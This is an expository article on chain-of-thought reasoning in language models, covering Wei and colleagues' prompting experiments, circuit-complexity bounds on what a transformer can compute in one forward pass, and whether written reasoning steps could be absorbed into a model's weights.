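# Chain-of-thought as serial computation, and whether it can be absorbed into a model's weights

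## Chain-of-thought prompting and the claim that it cannot be absorbed into weights

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer, such as the intermediate sums of a word problem. Models that write such steps first correctly answer many questions that they get wrong when they answer immediately. Because the model must write the steps anew for every question, researchers have asked whether training could make them unnecessary. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in use) would then do the work of the written steps. In December 2024 a group of machine-learning researchers wrote, in passing, that this cannot happen. Whether they were right depends on what writing a step does for the model.

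### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models today are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the transformer that is close to the design of the GPT models.

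The model first turns each token into a list of numbers and adds numbers that mark the token's position in the sequence. These lists then pass through a stack of layers that share one design but have separate weights. Each layer has an attention part, which lets each position gather information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that transforms the numbers at each position. After the last layer, an output step converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

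For a longer text the model repeats the pass. It appends the new token to the sequence and runs the layers on the longer input. Let TF stand for one pass followed by the choice of the most probable token, and let the question consist of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. Then

xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ)

xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁)

and so on until the answer appears. (Many deployed systems draw the token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the top one. The feedback works in the same way.)

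Within a single pass, information moves only up the stack. The numbers at layer 5 depend on those at layer 4, for the same position and earlier ones, and nothing the top layer computes can return to the bottom layer. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token becomes part of the next input and all the layers can then process any intermediate result it expresses. If a model has 80 layers, an immediate answer involves at most 80 layer operations in sequence. If the model writes 100 tokens first, the sequence can be as long as 101 × 80, or 8,080. A longer question does not lengthen the sequence, because the layers process all of the question's positions in parallel.

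Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the computation the same way in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They connect the outputs of one pass to the inputs of the next, treat the result as one large circuit, and measure the longest path in it from one readable token to another. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that in a standard transformer the length of that path is proportional to the number of layers, provided that written tokens count as readable.

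### Repeated squaring: serial work, parallel work and amortization

In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. An example is starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring the number and keeping the remainder after division by 101, which gives 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. (The third result comes from 81 × 81 = 6,561, which is 64 × 101 with 97 left over.) Five people with calculators would finish no sooner than one, because each would have to wait for the previous result. In parallel computation, the steps don't depend on each other. For example, five people could square the unrelated numbers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 at the same time, getting the remainders 9, 25, 49, 20 and 68 in the time of a single squaring.

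A network's depth is the number of layers that act one after another, and its width is the amount of work done in parallel within each layer. Suppose, for illustration, that one layer can do one squaring modulo 101 at each position. A five-layer network can then get from 3 to 54 in a single pass. A four-layer network only gets to 16, and extra width does not help, because it only lets the network square more numbers at once. With a chain of thought, even a one-layer network can reach 54 by writing 9, reading it back, writing 81, and so on. Li and colleagues chose repeated squaring as one of their test tasks because complexity theorists conjecture that it is inherently serial.

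To amortize a computation is to do it once, during training, so that the trained model can give the result without repeating the work for each question. The squaring example can be amortized too. Division by 101 leaves only 101 possible remainders, so a programmer could calculate in advance the result of five squarings for each one (2 gives 68, 3 gives 54, 5 gives 52) and train a model on the whole table. When asked about 3, the model would then answer 54 at once.

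A table of 101 rows is small enough for almost any network, but a 300-digit modulus would need about 10³⁰⁰ rows, which no network can hold. If the task also requires a million squarings instead of five, and the modulus has no convenient structure, there is no known way to get the final result without computing the intermediate ones. The same procedure is therefore easy to absorb into the weights when it is small and, as far as anyone can tell, impossible to absorb when it is large. Any general claim about whether serial computation can be absorbed has to account for both cases.

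### Eight worked examples in a prompt

The standard reference for chain of thought is a paper from Google's Brain team. Before it, researchers usually trained networks to produce intermediate steps. Ling and colleagues did this from scratch in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues did it in 2021 by further training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Both needed a large collection of written-out solutions, which is expensive to make. For tasks without intermediate steps, there was a cheaper technique called few-shot prompting, which the GPT-3 paper had made popular. The user places a handful of solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights.

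*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) adds worked solutions to few-shot prompts. Its prompt contains eight short arithmetic problems, with the working written between each question and its answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The ordinary few-shot version gives only the answer, 39. The chain-of-thought version shows that the sisters had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates in total and that 74 − 35 = 39 remain, then states the answer. A model given these eight examples and a new question tends to write out its own working before it answers.

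The authors did not tune the eight examples, and they used the same set for four of their five collections of word problems. For the fifth, a multiple-choice algebra test, they took four worked solutions from its training data. They tried the method on five families of models: GPT-3 in four sizes, Google's LaMDA in five (422 million to 137 billion parameters, or weights), PaLM in three (8, 62 and 540 billion), UL2 (20 billion) and OpenAI's code model Codex. They did no further training, so the weights were identical with and without the chain, and any difference in the scores must come from the prompt and what the model wrote in response.

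Chain-of-thought prompting became famous for its result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions. PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of them when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote a chain of thought. The best earlier system, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task and paired with a second model that ranked its candidate solutions, had reached 55%, only slightly less. Wei and Zhou (2022) give a fairer comparison in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, a blog post for a general audience. They quote 58% for PaLM with an external calculator doing the arithmetic, which the fine-tuned systems also had. They also report that a majority vote over many chains raised the score to 74%.

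In the same comparison, Wei and colleagues report a score of 33% for an earlier system, a fine-tuned GPT-3 without the ranking model. Cobbe and colleagues had also trained that model to write out its steps, so the figure does not measure what training achieves without a chain. Of the four systems compared, only PaLM with ordinary prompting answered without writing out steps, and it had not been trained to do so.

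### Where the chain helped

Model size mattered a great deal. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by models of increasing size, using prompts that differed only in whether their examples included the working.

| Model | Parameters | Answer at once | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
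| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Small models did slightly worse with a chain of thought. They wrote fluent working that made no sense, then followed it to a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues say the benefit appears only at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. A chain evidently lets a model combine steps it can already perform with some reliability, so it does little for a model that can't perform them.

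The benefit of the chain also depended on the number of steps in the problem. On the subset of the MAWPS collection that requires only one operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without the chain, and GPT-3 scored two points lower with it. On the multi-step subset, the chain raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3's from 33.8% to 91.7%. One would expect this pattern if the chain supplies serial computation, but it should be read with some caution because the one-step problems left little room for improvement.

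One GSM8K problem has Josh buy a house for $80,000 and spend $50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150%, and asks for his profit. The increase is $120,000, the new value $200,000, the total spending $130,000 and the profit $70,000. This takes four operations, but the total spending can be calculated independently of the increase and the new value, so the longest dependent sequence has three. Large transformers have dozens of layers. A layer is not equivalent to an arithmetic step, and reading the question also takes layers, but PaLM 540B probably did not fail four in five questions when answering directly because three operations exceeded its depth. More likely, its training had not taught it to carry out such a sequence across its layers. If so, the limit that the chain removed came partly from training, and more training might remove it without the chain.

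The gains from chain-of-thought prompting were uneven outside arithmetic. PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 95.4% when judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, such as one saying that a soccer player caught a pass in an American football match. On CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose by less than two points, and GPT-3's fell by six.

Two artificial tasks come closest to pure step-by-step work. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". PaLM 540B got about 8% of two-word names right when it answered directly and about 99% with a chain of thought. The examples in the prompt contained only two-word names, but with a chain the model still solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63% of four-word names, while direct answers to these were almost all wrong. In the other task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip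 it and others do not, and the model must say which side is up at the end. LaMDA 137B scored 49% when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 99.6% with a chain.

Chain-of-thought took LaMDA from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on the coin task, although the task does not require it. A gain of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a chain is necessary. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a network can compute in parallel, without tracking the coin from person to person. Li and colleagues found that a single-layer transformer learns the equivalent problem on strings of bits, and PaLM 540B could already solve the two-person version without a chain.

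### Three ways of taking the chain apart

Unlike an ordinary prompt, a prompt with worked examples elicits an equation, makes the model produce more tokens, and shows it relevant material. Any of these might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues therefore ran three variants, each of which keeps one of these features and drops the rest of the chain. The figures below are percentages for LaMDA 137B. GSM8K has the hardest problems of the three collections, while many problems in ASDiv and MAWPS take only a step or two.

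| What the model writes | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The equation variant tests whether the chain helps only by giving the model a formula to evaluate. That explanation fails on GSM8K, where the equation alone scored slightly below direct answers. On easier datasets, the equation brought more of the chain's benefit, nearly all of it on ASDiv and about half on MAWPS. Wei and colleagues infer that the wording of GSM8K problems is too involved for the model to turn into a formula in one step, so it needs sentences in between. They give the example of a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in twenty minutes and 25% more in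 the next twenty. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With a chain, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period and answered 9. LaMDA misread the problem when it wrote the equation, but the equation happens to equal 9, the correct answer, so the model also made an arithmetic error.

In the dots variant, the model writes as many dots as the required equation has characters, and then the answer. The dots were meant to give the model the extra computation of a chain without the content. They did not improve the score, and Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation by itself cannot be the reason chains help.

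The experiment leaves open the hypothesis that chains help by supplying serial computation, which bears directly on the claim about weights. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so apart from their number, the dots carry no intermediate result from the last layer back to the first. One could append them to the question in advance and get the answer from a single pass over the whole sequence. The dots therefore add width, in the form of positions where the layers can work in parallel, but no depth. The experiment rules out only the explanation that the gain comes from extra room for parallel work, given to a model that never learned to use it.

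Wei and colleagues also take the result as a sign that expressing the steps in natural language has value. The dots cannot establish this, because they lack both serial content and language. Li and colleagues point to work in which models improved when simply told to think step by step, without examples, and to work in which examples with incorrect steps still helped. They take these findings as a reason to think that the form of the chain matters at least as much as what the examples teach.

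When the examples in the prompt gave the reasoning after the answer, scores on all three datasets stayed within about 1.5 points of direct answering. A plot in the paper shows the same pattern on GSM8K for PaLM 540B. These examples contained the same worked material as the standard chain-of-thought prompt, so they should also have helped if the benefit came from calling up relevant knowledge. The steps must therefore come before the answer to be useful, as expected if the model computes its answer from them. Of the three variants, this one supports the serial account most clearly.

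LaMDA's improvement on GSM8K did not depend on the exact wording of the examples. It scored 14.3% with the original set, and 15.5% and 17.6% when two other co-authors wrote the reasoning steps. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% scored without chain-of-thought prompting. Wording mattered more on some other tasks. On the coin task, one author's examples produced 99.6% and another's 71.4%. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked before a third succeeded.

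Wei and colleagues also read the chains of thought. Among 50 GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly, the working was sound in all but one or two cases (the main text and the appendix differ on the number). Among 50 wrong answers, a little under half had working that needed only a small repair, most often adding one missing step (22% of the wrong answers). In one example, the model was asked how many instructions two recipes contain in total, one with 20 and the other with twice as many. It correctly worked out 40 for the longer recipe but left out the step of adding the 20, and its final answer of 40 followed the incomplete working.

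All of this evidence comes from models with fixed weights. It shows that written steps help such models, but only when the steps precede the answer. None of these experiments trained a model to answer without written steps, so they don't show how well it could do after such training. The LaMDA model that scored 6.5% on direct answers, for example, had no training in giving direct answers to problems of this kind.

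The scores describe models from 2022 and earlier, so they don't show what a current model can do with or without a chain. Prompting is also no longer the main source of chains. Developers now train models to write long reasoning without needing worked examples from the user. They do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that succeed. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this the normal design for difficult problems.

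### The remark of December 2024

As chains of thought grew longer, it mattered more whether a model could do without them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer this flatly in one sentence of *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical paper on how a model can improve by training on its own best outputs. The paper is mainly about best-of-N sampling, which draws N independent answers to a question, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much computation as a single answer. Huang and colleagues study whether training the model on the winning answers can make a single draw about as good as the best of many. They call this amortizing the cost of the search.

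Such training can succeed only if the network can represent what it has to learn. Huang and colleagues state this as a formal assumption. In Remark 4.1 they discuss how reasonable it is, along with a second assumption, that the original model already gives good answers a fair probability. They note that a model may need to do serial computation while answering, for instance through a chain of thought, to give good answers at all. They then write that "recent work shows that such serial computation cannot be amortized", citing the paper by Li and colleagues and Malach (2023), *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. They add that their own method amortizes the parallel computation of best-of-N sampling, for which the question of what a network can represent is different.

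The statement about chains sounds like a stronger claim than its position in the text supports. It stands in a subordinate clause that opens with "although" and is there to head off an objection. A reader who has heard that serial work cannot go into the weights might doubt whether the work of best-of-N sampling can, and Huang and colleagues reply that the N answers do not depend on one another. The accompanying theorem takes the assumption about representation as given and does not use the clause, so it would hold even if the clause were false. The method does not require the chain to disappear, either. An "answer" here is everything the model writes in response to the question, so if the winning answers contain written steps, the trained model learns to write such steps too. Huang and colleagues had no need to test whether a chain can be trained away, and they relied on the two papers they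 cite for that part of the contrast.

Li and colleagues prove a result about expressiveness, while Malach's result is about learnability. Li and colleagues show which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve under any setting of its weights, with and without a chain. If no setting solves a problem without a chain, more data or better training will not let the network do without one. Malach studies what a simple next-token predictor can learn efficiently when its training data include the intermediate steps, and how many steps the data must contain. In this case suitable weights may well exist but be hard to find from questions and final answers alone. Malach explicitly leaves aside the prompting of large models already trained on a broad body of text, which is the setting of Wei and colleagues' experiments.

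In the squaring example, an expressiveness result would show whether a network of a given depth could compute the millionth remainder from 3 in one pass, whatever its weights. A learnability result would show whether a network could learn the rule from training on only starting numbers and final remainders. A negative expressiveness result would rule out every training method for that network and that problem, while a negative learnability result would rule out only that kind of training. The network might still learn the rule if it were shown the steps during training and they were later withdrawn.

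The phrase "cannot be amortized" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of obstacle, and it omits the conditions attached to each. It doesn't specify a number of layers, a class of problems or a training method, and it doesn't exclude cases like the table of 101 remainders, where absorption is easy. The question is how far the two results, separately or together, support such a broad claim.

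## The case from circuit complexity: a fixed number of layers is not enough

To find out which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights, Li and colleagues compare it with a simpler device, the Boolean circuit. Complexity theorists already know a good deal about what shallow circuits cannot do. If a shallow circuit can reproduce every forward pass, then no amount of training will let a forward pass solve a problem that shallow circuits cannot.

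### Boolean circuits and four classes of problem

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits and feeds them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The wires between gates never form a loop. The circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures serial work, as the number of layers does in a network.

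A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes group problems by how fast the circuits must grow with n. In all four classes below, circuit size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | Depth as n grows | Gates |
|---|---|---|
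| AC0 | fixed | NOT; AND and OR with any number of inputs |
| TC0 | fixed | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | NOT; AND and OR with two inputs |
| P/poly | unlimited | AND, OR, NOT |

Each class contains the one above it. P/poly also contains P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time.

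The coin task from Wei and colleagues' experiments, which asks whether the number of flips is odd or even, is a problem theorists call parity, and it separates the first two classes. An NC1 circuit can combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish 1,024 bits in ten rounds. A TC0 circuit can solve parity in a fixed number of levels for strings of any length. Majority gates with some constant extra inputs test whether the string contains at least k ones, for every k at once. A few more levels of gates then check whether, for some odd k, there are at least k ones but not at least k + 1, which is true exactly when the number of ones is odd. AC0 circuits cannot solve parity. An AND gate tests only whether all its inputs are ones, an OR gate tests only whether any of them are, and a shallow circuit of such gates could count only by listing the odd patterns one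 by one, of which there are already about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for 50 bits.

Theorists have therefore proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. Most believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

### How much one forward pass can compute

Within a layer, the network does the same arithmetic at every position in parallel. Attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions, and these long sums are the hard part for a shallow circuit. If a circuit of fixed depth can compute such a sum, then a circuit of fixed depth can compute a whole layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed.

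Earlier analyses had placed a forward pass in TC0, but under the assumption that the network computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding two ones to 256 one at a time therefore gives 256, but adding the ones together first gives 258. Li and colleagues assume rounding after every addition and prove two upper bounds on what a transformer can compute without a chain of thought.

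The first bound applies to networks that store every number in a fixed number of bits, however long the question is. One pass of such a network stays within AC0, even if the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers at each position) grows polynomially with n. On long enough questions, the network therefore cannot count, or even tell whether a count is odd or even. The proof looks at how the network adds up numbers. A running total can take only finitely many values, and adding the same number to two totals and rounding never reverses their order. Keeping track of odd and even would require swapping two values, which order-preserving steps cannot do. Results from automata theory then place the whole sum in AC0.

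Under the second bound, the number of bits can grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to number all the positions in the question. One pass then stays within TC0. Li and colleagues prove this for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. It is an open question whether it also holds for floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, when the network rounds at every step.

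With logarithmic precision and polynomial embedding size, the second bound is exact: for every problem in TC0, there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that solves it in one pass. This supports the case for absorption. People multiply and divide long numbers digit by digit, but both problems are in TC0, so a network with suitable weights could give the product of two 50-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The theorem doesn't establish how many layers that would take in practice or whether training would find the weights.

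### One written token for each gate

A chain of thought can remove this limit. Li and colleagues prove that if circuits with T gates solve a problem, where T grows polynomially with n, then a transformer with only two layers can solve it by writing about T tokens, however deep the circuits are. This holds even with a fixed number of bits per number and an embedding size proportional to log n.

They prove this by constructing the weights. A circuit with two inputs and two gates shows how the construction works. Tokens 1 and 2 are the inputs x₁ and x₂. Gate 3 computes NOT x₁, and gate 4 computes the AND of x₂ and gate 3, so the circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The weights store the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Positions 2 and 3 hold the instructions for gates 3 and 4, respectively. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1,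 the model runs as follows.

| Pass | Instruction at the last position | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT of token 1 | 0 | 1 (becomes token 3) |
| 2 | AND of tokens 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 (the answer) |

In each pass, attention in the first layer fetches the gate's first input, and attention in the second layer fetches the other. Both layers look up the input by its address. Every position carries its own address in binary, and the last position also carries the address it needs. The construction gives a matching address a score of 0 and every other address a very negative score. When the network exponentiates the scores, the same coarse rounding that stops it from counting turns the exponentials of the negative scores into exactly 0, so all the attention goes to the one matching position.

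The feed-forward part of the second layer then computes the gate. If a and b are the values fetched and c is 0 for NOT and 1 for AND, it calculates

relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

where relu replaces a negative number by 0. In the first pass a and c are both 0, so the first term is 1 and the second is 0 whatever b is. In the second pass all three values are 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

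Each new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so a circuit with a thousand gates in a row takes a thousand passes through the same two layers. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment to the lack of this feedback. The construction needs little memory. If the question and the chain together have a million tokens, an address takes 20 bits and each position holds 66 numbers.

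Transformers with polynomially long chains can therefore solve every problem in P/poly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had shown a similar contrast for particular problems, with an impossibility result for bounded-depth transformers that answer directly. Li and colleagues cover a whole class with a single construction. Someone must already have the circuit and be able to write it into the weights, so the result is about expressiveness, not learning.

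One gate per token also underestimates what a written step can do. If the embedding size can grow polynomially and the precision logarithmically, each token can carry the result of a whole TC0 circuit. A model that writes T tokens then has the power of about T such circuits, connected in any order.

### Why no training method can get around the bound

The definition behind the upper bounds allows amortization in its most extreme form. The number of layers has to be the same for every n, but the weights may differ from one length to the next, and nothing limits how anyone finds them. Before the first question arrives, a developer could spend a century working out the best weights for questions of 1,000 tokens and another century on questions of 1,001 tokens. If a problem lies outside TC0, even this is not enough for a log-precision, fixed-point transformer. For any number of layers and any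 polynomial limit on embedding size, every setting of the weights gets some questions wrong. A deployed model is more limited still, because it has to use one set of weights for all lengths.

The bound depends on two restrictions. The first is the polynomial limit on circuit size. Without it, a circuit only a few levels deep could solve any problem by looking up the answer in a complete table, with up to 2ⁿ rows for questions of n bits. The limit allows the table of 101 remainders but rules out tables that grow like the one with 10³⁰⁰ rows.

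The second restriction is that the theorem covers only networks with a fixed number of layers. It doesn't apply if a developer adds layers as the questions get longer. A modest network can do five squarings, and a deep one may be able to do a hundred. The theorem becomes relevant when the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the question and no shortcut exists, because any fixed number of layers will then eventually be too few.

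### Composing permutations of five objects

Li and colleagues use a card-shuffling problem to show what a single pass cannot do. Five cards start in a row in the order 1 2 3 4 5. The instruction (2 3 1 4 5) moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the card in place 3 to place 2, and the card in place 1 to place 3, and leaves the other two where they are. The task is to determine whether following a list of such instructions returns the cards to their original order. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 possible shuffles S5.

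In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instructions are (2 3 1 4 5), (1 2 4 3 5) and (5 4 3 2 1). The first produces the row 2 3 1 4 5. The second swaps the cards in places 3 and 4, giving 2 3 4 1 5, and the third reverses the row, giving 5 1 4 3 2. A model with a chain can write down each row and needs only the latest one to continue. Since there are only 120 possible rows, a small fixed circuit can handle each instruction, and a chain of length proportional to n is enough.

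Without the chain, no fixed number of layers appears to be enough for the task. The argument rests on a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, that S5 is complete for NC1, meaning that shallow circuits can translate any NC1 problem into a list of shuffles. Central to his method is an AND gate made from shuffles. One shuffle, σ, represents a true statement A, another, τ, represents a true statement B, and doing nothing represents a false statement. The gate performs σ, then τ, then undoes σ, then undoes τ, skipping the moves for any statement that is false. If A is false, only τ and its reversal remain, so the cards return to where they were, and the same happens if B is false. If both are true, the cards end up rearranged, provided the order of σ and τ makes a difference.

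With five cards, one can choose σ and τ so that the resulting rearrangement can serve as input to another gate of the same kind, and so on through the levels of a circuit. This fails with four cards or fewer, because the combined moves always cancel out after a few levels. Tracking these smaller shuffles is within TC0, even though the order of the moves still matters.

If a TC0 circuit could solve the S5 problem, TC0 circuits could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Assuming they are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the S5 problem for all lengths in one pass. Depth that grows with log n would be enough, because neighbouring shuffles can be combined in pairs. The result therefore does not show that the shuffles have to be done one at a time.

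### What is proved and what is assumed

How firm the gap between answering directly and writing a chain is depends on the precision of the network's arithmetic.

| Bits per number | One pass stays within | Problem that a chain solves and one pass does not | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC0 | Parity; S5 | Proved |
| Proportional to log n | TC0 | S5 | Holds if TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Proportional to log n | TC0 | Evaluating a given circuit | Holds if TC0 differs from P/poly |

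The assumption in the last row, that TC0 differs from P/poly, is the weaker of the two. It follows if TC0 differs from the smaller class NC1, but the reverse need not be true. Most complexity theorists would be very surprised if either assumption failed, so it is reasonable to rely on both. They are still conjectures, however, so the claim "cannot be amortized" is also conditional.

The result in the first row is the only separation that needs no conjecture, but it has the least bearing on practice because small networks can compute parity, the task it rules out, at ordinary lengths. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the result applies to them. Yet the one-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained on parity still solved it. They explain that their strings were too short for the limit to appear, and that at such lengths 16-bit numbers behave like logarithmic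 precision.

Unconditional bounds also exist for much weaker models. For example, a single-layer transformer whose attention picks out one position needs exactly ℓ written steps to apply ℓ functions in succession. It also needs k written steps to find the k-th 1 in a string. A circuit that can count does this at fixed depth, so these bounds come partly from the weakness of the model.

All the results in the table concern what happens as n grows without limit. Given the assumption, they imply that an 80-layer network fails on S5 at some length, but they don't show whether that length is 50 shuffles or 50 million. For any maximum length, a large enough network can answer every question up to that length.

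The results are also about worst cases, because in this theory a network solves a problem only if it is right on every input. A network that fails this standard may still score well on a test. In the S5 problem, for example, random shuffles return the cards to their original order only one time in 120, so a model that always answers "no" is right more than 99% of the time without computing anything. A user who can accept occasional errors might therefore get acceptable answers in one pass, even to a problem that the network cannot formally solve.

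### How long the chain has to be

In this theory, a chain adds power only if it is long enough. Li and colleagues show that a model with a chain of O(log n) tokens (at most some constant times log n) stays in the same complexity class as a model with no chain, which is AC0 or TC0 depending on precision. Their proof gives a way to absorb such a chain.

Suppose the model writes T tokens, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2ᵀ possible chains. A circuit can have a separate part for each chain that checks whether the model would have written it. The model needs the first four tokens to compute the fifth, but each candidate chain already contains them, so the circuit can check all T tokens at once and its depth stays fixed. Exactly one candidate passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. The circuit's size, however, grows with the number of candidates, which is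 1,024 when T is 10 and about 10³⁰ when T is 100. When T is log₂ n, there are n candidates, so the circuit stays within the polynomial size allowed.

The same method works for repeatedly squaring 3 modulo 101. To get the fifth result, 54, a parallel machine could try all 101⁴ (about 104 million) sequences of four intermediate remainders. For each sequence, it would check separately whether the first number is the square of 3, whether the second is the square of the first, and so on. Only the sequence 9, 81, 97, 16 passes every check.

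This method is hopeless for real models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a chain of just ten tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms. When the chain's length is logarithmic in n, the number of possible chains is still polynomial in n, but the exponent is enormous. The argument still refutes the unqualified claim that serial computation cannot be amortized, since short serial computations can be replaced by a polynomial amount of parallel computation, which the theory allows.

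Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, map out what longer chains add. They use one transformer for all lengths, with precision that grows logarithmically, and compare it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They relate the number of written tokens t(n) to the machine's time and memory:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

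CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right side is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. The left inclusion holds because a transformer can carry out one step of the machine for each token it writes. A Turing machine can also solve every problem in CoT(t(n)) in at most roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

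For a question of length n, the consequences are these:

- **Logarithmic chains** stay within L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. Unless L equals a larger class, they cannot settle whether a network of one-way roads leads from one town to another.
- **Linear chains** are enough for every regular language, the class of problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading. Parity and S5 both belong to it.
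- **Quadratic chains** are enough for the one-way roads.
- **Polynomial chains** give exactly P.

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps. This is unsurprising, because the enumeration argument shows that such chains are in TC0 whenever a single pass is. For chains of polynomial length, Merrill and Sabharwal get P, while Li and colleagues get P/poly because they allow separate weights for each input length. Those weights can contain information that no program could compute. Li and colleagues note that their result also becomes exactly P if a program must be able to generate the weights from the input length n.

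The lower limits in this scheme depend on changes to the standard transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume idealised attention spread evenly over the positions it selects, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a modified form of normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between layers). The upper limits hold with or without these changes, and those on short chains matter more for amortization than the lower limits do.

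### Four tasks, with and without the steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks to see whether the predicted gap appears. In the first, the network adds a list of numbers modulo 7 or modulo 2, which TC0 circuits can do. The other three tasks should be inherently serial if the usual conjectures hold. In one, the network composes shuffles from S5 and gives the whole final order. Another is repeated squaring. The last is the circuit value problem, in which the network reads a description of a circuit and gives the circuit's output. That problem is complete for P, so if a TC0 circuit could solve it, every problem in P would be in TC0.

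For each task and each length of question, they trained networks of various depths from scratch. The embedding size was 512, and training ran for up to a million steps, each with 64 newly generated examples. The networks learned under one of three conditions:

- **Base:** the network learns to give the final answer immediately.
- **Cot:** it learns to write the intermediate results after the question and then the answer, reading back each result before it produces the next.
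- **Hint:** it learns to output the intermediate results at the positions of the question itself, but never receives them as input.

The hint condition deals with an obvious objection. A network that learns from chains sees the correct value of every intermediate result, while a base network sees only the final one. The chain might therefore help by providing more information during training, with no need for additional serial steps. Take the sum of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 modulo 7, whose running totals are 1, 3, 6, 3, 1 and 0. In the hint condition, the network has to output 3 when it reaches the number 4, so it gets the same running totals to learn from as a network with a chain. When it moves on to the 5, however, that 3 is not part of its input, and it has to work out the next total from the original numbers. A difference between hint and base therefore shows the value of the extra labels,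 and a difference between cot and hint shows what is gained by reading the results back. (The chain also makes the sequence longer, which adds room for parallel work, so the control is not perfect.)

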